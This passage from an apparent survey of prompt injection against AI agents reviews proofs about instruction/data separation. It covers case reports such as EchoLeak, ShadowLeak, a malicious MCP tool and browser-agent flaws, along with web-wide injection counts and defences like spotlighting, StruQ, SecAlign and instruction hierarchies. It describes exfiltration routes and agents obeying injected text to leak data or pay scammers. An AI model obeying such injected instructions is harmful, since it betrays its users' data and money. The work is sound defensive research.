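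The plain-prompt scores probably overstate the problem. The test put the data in the user's message, where chat models learn to answer questions. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a newer training method, also points out that simple word matching would count a model as failing if it quoted a probe without obeying it.

Newer models still confuse pasted text with the user's own words, even when nobody is attacking them. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models by giving them a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The remark ended up in the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 19 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32 percent for GPT-5.6-sol.

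Markers around the pasted text cut those rates to 2 and 11.7 percent. When the prompt also included an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers, neither model made the mistake in 300 examples. This is good evidence that current models can keep to a clearly marked boundary in ordinary use. It is little evidence about attacks, because the remarks contained no requests and were not written to deceive.

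Ye and colleagues studied how four open-weight models internally represent text that imitates another source. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they put text written like a user's request inside tool tags, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

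### What the proofs rule out

Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no model of the current kind can guarantee protection. By their standard, decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool may depend on the meaning of untrusted text, but not on its wording or encoding.

The proof first considers an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the observer's error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations that the two kinds of text produce. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so any overlap means the observer will make some errors. Attention also brings untrusted text into the calculation behind the model's decisions. The same meaning can be worded in practically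 endless ways and training covers only some of them, so training cannot guarantee the right decision for the rest.

The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later representations, which also reflect context. The last step of their proof shows that the untested wordings come without a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any of them will work. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, both models refused every time. A model-level safeguard could still stop nearly all attacks in practice, and the proof does not predict how many.

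*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar limit for wrappers, programs that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and always turns similar prompts into similar outputs, it must let through some prompts on the edge of being unsafe. The result does not cover systems that can reject a prompt or changes to the model's architecture.

### Building a boundary into the model

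The proof by Pant and colleagues also does not cover some designs, including models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components and systems where outside software authorises each tool call. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The word "send" is therefore represented differently in an email than in an instruction. The surrounding software labels the data tokens, and an attacker cannot change those labels by typing a tag.

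After ordinary training without examples of attacks, models with the rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher for separation on SEP than the same models without it, with little change in usefulness. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead, and the models obeyed it almost twice as often.

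These results are promising for such a small change, but they come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, tested in single exchanges against attacks that nobody had adapted to the method. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. ASIDE is still weaker than a parameterised query, because the model receives a reliable label but has to learn what to do with it, and the attacks that still succeed show that it doesn't always learn this.

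### When outside text should matter

Even perfect separation would not catch the invented meeting in the calendar example. The stranger's entry can state a false time and place without containing any instruction, and the assistant correctly treats these details as data and passes them on to the boss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general objection that false data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the model follows no outside instructions.

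Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think separation is the wrong goal for capable agents. Abdelnabi also co-wrote the first paper on indirect prompt injection and the SEP study. In the 2026 paper's example, someone requests a travel refund by email and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine requests, but one that believes them will pay out on false ones.

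Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a real approval and one with a forgery. Under any fixed policy, the agent must pay with the same probability in both. Raising that probability helps the attacker, and lowering it blocks more honest requests. Better separation of instructions from data does not remove this trade-off, because the agent still would not know whether the approval is real.

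Some mistakes of this kind are easier to prevent. In one experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to contact an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34 percent of cases, but never did so after the user stated explicitly that outside messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65 to 12 percent.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that indistinguishable situations will always arise, since that depends on what the agent can check. A builder can therefore improve the trade-off by adding checks, such as looking up the approval in the company's own records or asking the user. The calendar assistant's software, for example, could ask the user to confirm any meeting with an unknown organiser before including it in the schedule.

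## Case reports and field counts from deployed systems

Researchers have successfully used prompt injection against products from most of the large AI companies. Nearly all the well-documented cases are demonstrations, and makers usually fixed the flaw soon after hearing about it. Academics and companies have also searched the public web for injected instructions and found thousands, many of them pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away.

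### From search chatbots to private data

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat through hidden text on web pages. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites Bing Chat as a case in which such text overrode the system's rules to phish users, or trick them into giving up personal information. Bing Chat had little access by today's standards, and the attacker still depended on what the user chose to type or click. The risk would have been lower if Bing Chat had read the open page only when asked, but a user who asked for a summary of a malicious page would still have been exposed.

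Once developers connected assistants to email and files, attackers no longer had to deceive the user. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 products and features in which researchers demonstrated data theft between April 2023 and February 2025. The list includes ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, and it can search the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

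The attacker's instructions were in the body of the email, worded like an ordinary business request. They had no effect until the user asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's program tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

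Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule that the user's program could load images only from approved addresses. The classifier missed the businesslike wording, and the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched material from other sites on request.

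The classifier is a model-level safeguard, but the filter and the list of addresses are ordinary software. This shows that design-level safeguards can also fail when their rules have gaps. Microsoft could find and close those gaps, but a classifier may always receive wording that is new to it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May, and that the whole repair took five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered that very slow, and attributed it partly to the time needed to explain a new kind of flaw to the right teams.

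Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts.

The only known attackers to use EchoLeak were researchers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate what happened when they call it the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a product in use. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main advance was that stealing the data required no click from the user.

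To prevent similar attacks, Reddy and Gujral propose separating outside emails from internal documents in the prompt, for example with tags. Tags are only a model-level safeguard. Withholding outside emails whenever Copilot handles internal files would have stopped this theft, but Copilot could then no longer answer questions that required both. Barring the user's program from automatically loading any address the model had written would have been less disruptive. Copilot would have kept the same access, and the attack would have needed the user to click a link.

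Researchers demonstrated a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent made this request from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers and network might see nothing. An effective limit would have had to apply to the agent itself, such as a rule that it could not open new web addresses after reading the inbox.

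### A tool that changed its description

Users can connect an assistant to more tools, often through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI assistants to other software. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, which the model reads. An attacker who writes a tool can put instructions in that description.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog post, recounts an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. The assistant was connected to the user's WhatsApp account and to a malicious tool that offered a random fact of the day. The malicious tool looked harmless when the user approved it, but it later changed its description. The new description altered how the model used the WhatsApp tool, and the assistant sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. A real attack could have exposed months of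 personal and business conversations.

The attacker did not need to break into WhatsApp, which carried a message from an authorised account, so a patch to WhatsApp would not have addressed the cause. The assistant's software could have kept a copy of each tool description the user approved and asked for approval again when one changed. It could also have prevented one tool's description from influencing calls to another. Pirch and colleagues found this isolation missing from all four agents they examined.

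SmarterArticles concludes that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant. This is true of approval that the user gives once, when connecting a tool, but a prompt before each message showing the full text and the recipient's number would have given the user a chance to notice the theft.

Responsibility for MCP's weaknesses is still disputed. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed what it considered a systemic flaw at the core of the protocol, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional.

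### Coding agents with keys

Many coding agents can run commands on a computer and use the credentials stored there. In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported that software projects were passing text from strangers directly to such agents. Aikido's Rein Daelman demonstrated the problem on the code repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

Daelman hid instructions in an issue, the kind of report outsiders use to describe bugs in a public project. According to SmarterArticles, the agent that processed the issue ran commands that exposed the project's Gemini key, GitHub token and Google Cloud access tokens. Depending on its permissions, a GitHub token can let its holder alter a project's code, which could harm everyone who later installs the software.

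Google patched the flaw within four days. The more general remedy is least privilege. An agent that reads reports from strangers should not hold valuable keys, and if it only sorts those reports, it does not need to run arbitrary commands.

An attacker can also reach a coding agent through the documentation it reads. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google Antigravity, a programming tool released in 2025. A web page disguised as a guide to connecting two programs contained the attacker's text in type too small for a person to notice. The text could make the agent collect credentials and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser it controlled. Restricting the browser to a few approved sites would have made the theft much harder.

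Other researchers got around lists of commands that agents could run without asking the user. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter of Trail of Bits, a security company, showed that several agents checked a command's name but not the options that followed it. Some apparently harmless commands can start other programs with certain options. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the security company Cymulate found a related flaw that let an attacker hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one. The flaw received a severity score of 8.7, and Anthropic patched it.

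These flaws explain Ariel Fogel's complaint that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier. A builder who cannot foresee every use of a command can run the agent in a sandbox without credentials or open network access, so a mistake in the list does less damage.

### Browser agents and the July 2026 attacks

A browser agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf, often while the user is logged in to email and other accounts. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the browser-security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into bypassing their safeguards. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported a test of seven popular AI browsers in early July. Four were vulnerable to attacks that made the agent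 hand over personal data.

Later that month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. One team, from Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work inside the browser. The team found that any other installed extension could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

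Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw high severity under normal settings and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude would then read data silently.

The attacker supplied no text, so this was not a prompt attack, but Claude still acted as a confused deputy by using its user's access for somebody else. This flaw is much easier to fix than prompt injection because ordinary software can verify a click. Even without that check, requiring the user to confirm each task before Claude opened their email would have limited the harm.

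The July attacks also included memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in the notes an agent keeps between conversations. The planted text can affect the agent long after the agent has left the page or email that contained it. Blocking the agent from saving notes while it handles untrusted content would limit memory poisoning, but would also prevent it from saving some useful notes.

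Constantin traces all four attacks to one flaw. All four are similar in that the agents had access to valuable data and acted without establishing who was asking, but the attacks need different fixes. For example, a company that verified every click would still be vulnerable to instructions in a web page.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that a single extension could hijack AI features in five products, including Claude. Some demonstrations gained access to files, sensors and browser data. An attacker must first get the user to install the extension, whereas EchoLeak required only the victim's email address.

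### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker could have written, and it has some way to send information out. Most of these cases involved all three.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
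| EchoLeak | The user's emails and files | An email from outside | The address of an image |
| ShadowLeak | A Gmail inbox | An email from outside | A web address the agent visited |
| WhatsApp demonstration | Message history | A tool's description | A WhatsApp message |
| Gemini CLI repository | Keys and access tokens | An issue from a stranger | Commands the agent ran |
| Google Antigravity | Credentials and code | A web page | A browser the agent controlled |

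Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out are each useful, but an agent with only two of them is much harder to use for theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker has nowhere to put the instructions, and without a way to send data out the attacker cannot collect anything.

According to Willison, makers promptly fixed almost all the flaws in these products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The ability to send data out is often the easiest capability to remove, because people buy an email assistant to read their private messages, including those from strangers. But software can send data in many ways, such as by loading an image or through a link that the user clicks. Makers can overlook one of them, as with the approved Teams service in EchoLeak.

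Makers have less control when users combine tools themselves. One MCP tool might read private files, another fetch web pages, and a third send messages, with no company responsible for the combination. GitHub's official MCP server had all three capabilities in a single tool. It could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can write, and publish proposed changes. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

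The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses some other harmful actions. An attacker who wants the calendar assistant to delete appointments needs neither private data nor a way to send it out. An agent with a payment tool can send money to a scammer without revealing any secrets, and some attacks that researchers have found on live websites attempt this.

### Counting injections on the public web

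These cases prove that attacks on real products are possible, but they don't show how often attackers try them or succeed. Researchers choose which products to examine and seldom publish their failures. Counting real attacks requires a different method.

The most thorough count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an academic study by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the archive's October 2025 edition. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

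They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other services that catalogue internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Few of these were attempts to steal anything. An injection could fall under more than one purpose in this classification:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
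| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

In the Common Crawl sample, operators had placed about 81 percent of the injections on their own sites, while less than 2 percent came from visitors' comments and other user interactions. Many operators were apparently trying to stop AI companies from collecting their material, so much of this activity is a dispute over who may use a website rather than an attack on its visitors.

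About 87 percent of the injections were invisible to people. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection at that time.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models followed them in 8 percent of runs when given a page as plain text, while the closed commercial models did so in 0.6 percent of runs across all formats.

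Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that the page's author had hidden the instructions. The fuller formats were not entirely safe either. They were often too long for a model to process, so some of the apparent resistance was a failure to complete the task. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

These rates apply to the mostly crude text that operators happened to put on their websites, and to models that could only write a summary. They do not predict how an agent with tools would respond to an attacker who had studied it. Even at a low rate, attacks can cause damage if thousands of agents visit the same page.

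Google searched the same archive and published its results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people review them. Most of the injections were pranks, instructions for AI summaries, or attempts to promote something or deter AI visitors. A small number were designed to steal data, and several would have deleted the user's files if an agent had obeyed them. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

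Google reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, the figure that attracted attention. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also has a commercial interest, since it makes AI agents and sells security services.

### What security companies found

Security companies have described more alarming pages, and they sell products meant to block them. In *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that it had found in December 2025. Hidden text on the page was meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 described this as the first such attack it had seen in the wild, but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

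Unit 42 also found pages designed to make agents buy running shoes, take out a subscription, donate money or delete a database. It ranked the attacks by their authors' apparent intent because it had little information about which methods worked. A one-line instruction to delete a database therefore counted as "critical", whether or not any agent had followed it.

In April 2026, Forcepoint, another security company, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Its examples include a page that asks for a secret key and one that tries to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal. Others look more like jokes or protests, such as a page that tells the model to refuse to discuss its contents and write a poem about corn instead. Sewani classifies this as denial of service, a term security specialists normally use for attacks that make a system unavailable.

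Sewani writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but the examples are web pages, and none documents a victim. The website with the PayPal instruction also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding up the companies' findings would count some attacks twice.

Sewani suggests that similar wording across several sites points to organised tools. A simpler explanation is that people copy phrases they have seen elsewhere. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections they found, but did not find evidence of coordination. Because they searched for familiar phrases, their results would also tend to look alike. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

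The clearest case of criminals seeking money comes from Zscaler, which also sells protection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler reported in July. One used a fake documentation page for programmers to tell coding agents that they had to buy a three-dollar licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the imitation as authentic.

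Zscaler tested its own agent on these pages with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model made that mistake when it also had the genuine site. The test does not show that any real user lost money. A payment tool that asked users to approve each new recipient would have given them a chance to stop the fraud, even with the four models that paid.

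Check Point, another seller of security products, looked for attacks in prompts that people or software had submitted. Its July 2026 report, as SmarterArticles summarises it, found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May and approached one percent of all the prompts the company observed. This rate is much higher than one web page in 124,000, but the two figures are compatible because an archive contains pages that AI systems may never read. A detection also does not mean that an attack succeeded, and the number of detections can rise because a company improves its detector or gains customers who use more agents.

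### What the detectors miss

All the searches for known phrases miss injections that are worded unusually. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because it excludes unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, and instructions inside images. A search of archived pages can also miss an injection because a website can show it only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's software.

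The more serious omission is private material. An archive of the public web would not contain the emails that began EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, or the tool description used in the WhatsApp demonstration. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has good reason to send an email instead of publishing a web page, so these searches may be least able to find the most damaging attempts.

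For the same reason, the shortage of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that attacks do little harm. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer concealed the email that had caused it, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data never passed through the victim's computer. The company that runs the assistant can more easily look for such thefts because it can record both what the model reads and where the system sends data.

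## Experiments with fixed attacks: marking, training and filtering

Field counts show that people attack AI systems but not which safeguards work, so researchers test a safeguard by running the same attacks on a model with and without it. Most tests of model-level safeguards have used a fixed set of attacks. Tests from before 2025 used models that companies have since replaced, so their results are mainly of historical interest, though researchers still build on the methods.

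### Marking untrusted text

The simplest safeguards change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of such methods developed at Microsoft. In spotlighting, the surrounding software alters outside text before the model receives it. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text.

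The simplest form of marking places symbols, called delimiters, before and after the document. Datamarking spreads a mark through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with a caret, so that a calendar entry becomes "Budget^meeting^at^noon". This marks every part of a long document as data. Encoding goes further and converts the document into a code such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that large models can read but most people can't.

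Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents. Each contained an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword did not count.

When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injected instruction in roughly 50 to 60 percent of cases. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to about 3 percent, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the models answered questions about the documents, the rate with datamarking was 8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 percent for GPT-4.

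Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them because the model made mistakes in decoding the text, but GPT-4 performed well with encoding on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them.

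An attacker can learn a datamark too, so the software should choose a new one at random for each request. If it picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, the attacker's chance of guessing the mark is 1/*N*^*k*. With five characters from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million. Even when the mark is this hard to forge, the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues could not say why spotlighting worked. Google later tried a version that inserted a mark every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the marks helped mainly by breaking the attacker's trigger words into unusual tokens, which the model was less likely to treat as commands. If so, the protection depends on how the attacker's words split, and the model has not learned to tell data from instructions. The Google researchers expected this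 version to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

Hines and colleagues also put a few examples of injections being correctly ignored in the prompt, which reduced the attack success rate to below 5 percent. They distrusted this result because the examples and the test attacks came from the same small set of known attacks. The same doubt applies to any safeguard tested on attacks that its developers chose.

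### AgentDojo: attacks on simulated workplaces

Making a model reply with a keyword is very different from making it empty someone's inbox. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, in which an agent uses working tools on invented data. It has four simulated workplaces and pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same workplace.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Combinations |
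|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one office task, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. The benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent must look for the task, such as a calendar entry. An ordinary program then inspects the simulated office to check whether the agent sent the security code and whether it answered the user correctly. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

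AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two kinds of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Scoring task completion and attack success separately helps distinguish a secure model from a weak one. In 2024, Command R+ had an attack success rate of only 1 percent, but it completed just 25 percent of the user tasks. It was often too weak to follow either the user's or the attacker's instructions. GPT-4o completed 69 percent of the tasks and was far easier to exploit. A capable model is not always so easy to exploit, since Claude 3 Opus completed 67 percent of the tasks with an attack success rate of 11 percent.

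Debenedetti and colleagues also tested sandwiching, in which the software repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the model reads the request after the stranger's text. With GPT-4o, sandwiching reduced attack success to 27.8 percent. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the rate without a safeguard as 47.7 percent in one table and 57.7 percent in another. Benign utility rose from 69 to 85.5 percent, probably because the repetition kept the model on its task. That gain alone makes such a simple safeguard worth having, but they expected it to fail against an attacker who knew about the repetition.

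Debenedetti and colleagues tried four general-purpose attack wordings on GPT-4o. Three succeeded in 4 to 6 percent of cases, and the fourth in 57.7 percent. A tester who had picked any one of the three weaker wordings would have thought GPT-4o fairly resistant. The benchmark's documentation therefore lists testing a safeguard with only the supplied attacks as an unsuitable use.

### Training with separate channels

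Marking relies on a model understanding an explanation in its prompt. Training can instead change how the model responds to text in a particular position. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is modelled on the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection. An application using StruQ supplies its prompt and its data separately, as a "structured query".

A program called the front end joins the instructions and the data, using reserved tokens to mark where each begins. It first deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating the deletion until none remain, because deleting one copy can join the pieces of another. An attacker therefore can't insert a genuine marker, but the model still has to learn to treat the markers as boundaries.

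The researchers began with a public collection of instructions, accompanying data and good answers. They left half of the examples unchanged to keep the model useful. In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction from another example to the data. In the remaining quarter, they added such an instruction along with a false answer and imitation markers, which make the original task look finished. In every case, they trained the model to produce the correct answer to the instruction in the prompt.

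The experiments used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, on 208 tasks in which an attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. The best handwritten attack succeeded in 96 percent of cases before training, and no handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2 percent afterwards. Quality scores changed little, from 67.2 to 67.6 percent for Llama and from 80.0 to 78.7 percent for Mistral. But attacks that used a program to search for effective strings of characters still succeeded in 58 percent of cases against the trained Llama and 56 percent against the trained Mistral.

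### Training with a wrong answer

StruQ trains the model on right answers but never identifies wrong ones. A language model can give so many answers that making the right one more likely does little to rule out a particular wrong one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the model pairs of answers to compare, one right and one wrong.

In one training example, the instruction is to write a Python function. The data contain a description of the function, which should determine whether a number is prime, and an unrelated question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. The unrelated question and its answer both come from another example in the same collection, so nobody has to write or label the rejected answers.

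Training then minimises the following quantity, known as the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the input with the injection, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, while the original model gives it π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model in training may drift from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the original model, or as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

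No handwritten attack succeeded against any of the five SecAlign models. The table shows the success rates of the strongest automatically optimised attacks. The researchers ran these attacks separately against each trained model, with full access to its internal values.

| Model | Unprotected | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |

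SecAlign did not lower the quality of either model's answers, whereas StruQ lowered Llama3's score by about 4.5 points. These were strong results for 2024 because the optimised attacks looked nothing like those in training. However, the attacker again only tried to make the model print one word in a single exchange. Later, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign.

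### Ranking instructions

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only prompt from data, but a chat product also has to settle conflicts between its maker and its user. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the system prompt over the user's messages, and those over tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that does not conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that sells cars should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

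To teach the model when to comply, the researchers split requests into parts, for example putting "write a poem" in the system prompt and "use Spanish" in the user's message. They then trained the model to give the same answer as if the whole request had come from one source. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked message, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue.

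"The Instruction Hierarchy" treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting with higher-priority instructions. To create training examples, it rewarded one model for writing injections that confused another, then placed these injections in search results. It trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the injections were absent.

Resistance to extraction of the system prompt improved by 63 percent, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30 percent even though the training included no jailbreaks. The trained model also did much better than one that only had the ranking explained in its system prompt. However, it more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

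OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking through sets of acceptable responses. Let *B*₀ contain every possible response, and let *Cᵢ* contain those that satisfy the instructions of the source ranked *i*. Then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if some response belongs to both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

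Each source can narrow the choice, but the model ignores a source whose instructions would leave no acceptable response.

Taken literally, this rule has a gap because it applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose the user asks the calendar assistant to send the schedule to their boss, and a stranger's entry asks for a copy to go to another address. The assistant can do both, so the rule allows the theft. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but the ranking alone does not show which instructions are malicious. The builder can close the gap by stating in the system prompt that the assistant may email only the boss. An explicit rule of this kind worked for GPT-5.4 in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment.

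Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks that a short program could mark, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tested it and revised it. GPT-5 Mini earned a reward when the program found that its answer followed the rule. GPT-5 Mini could have scored well by refusing everything, so other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

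After training, the average score on 16 resistance tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, although the score for conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86 percent. The trained model got the maximum score on an internal set of fixed injections against agents, so that set is no longer much use for comparing GPT-5 Mini's successors.

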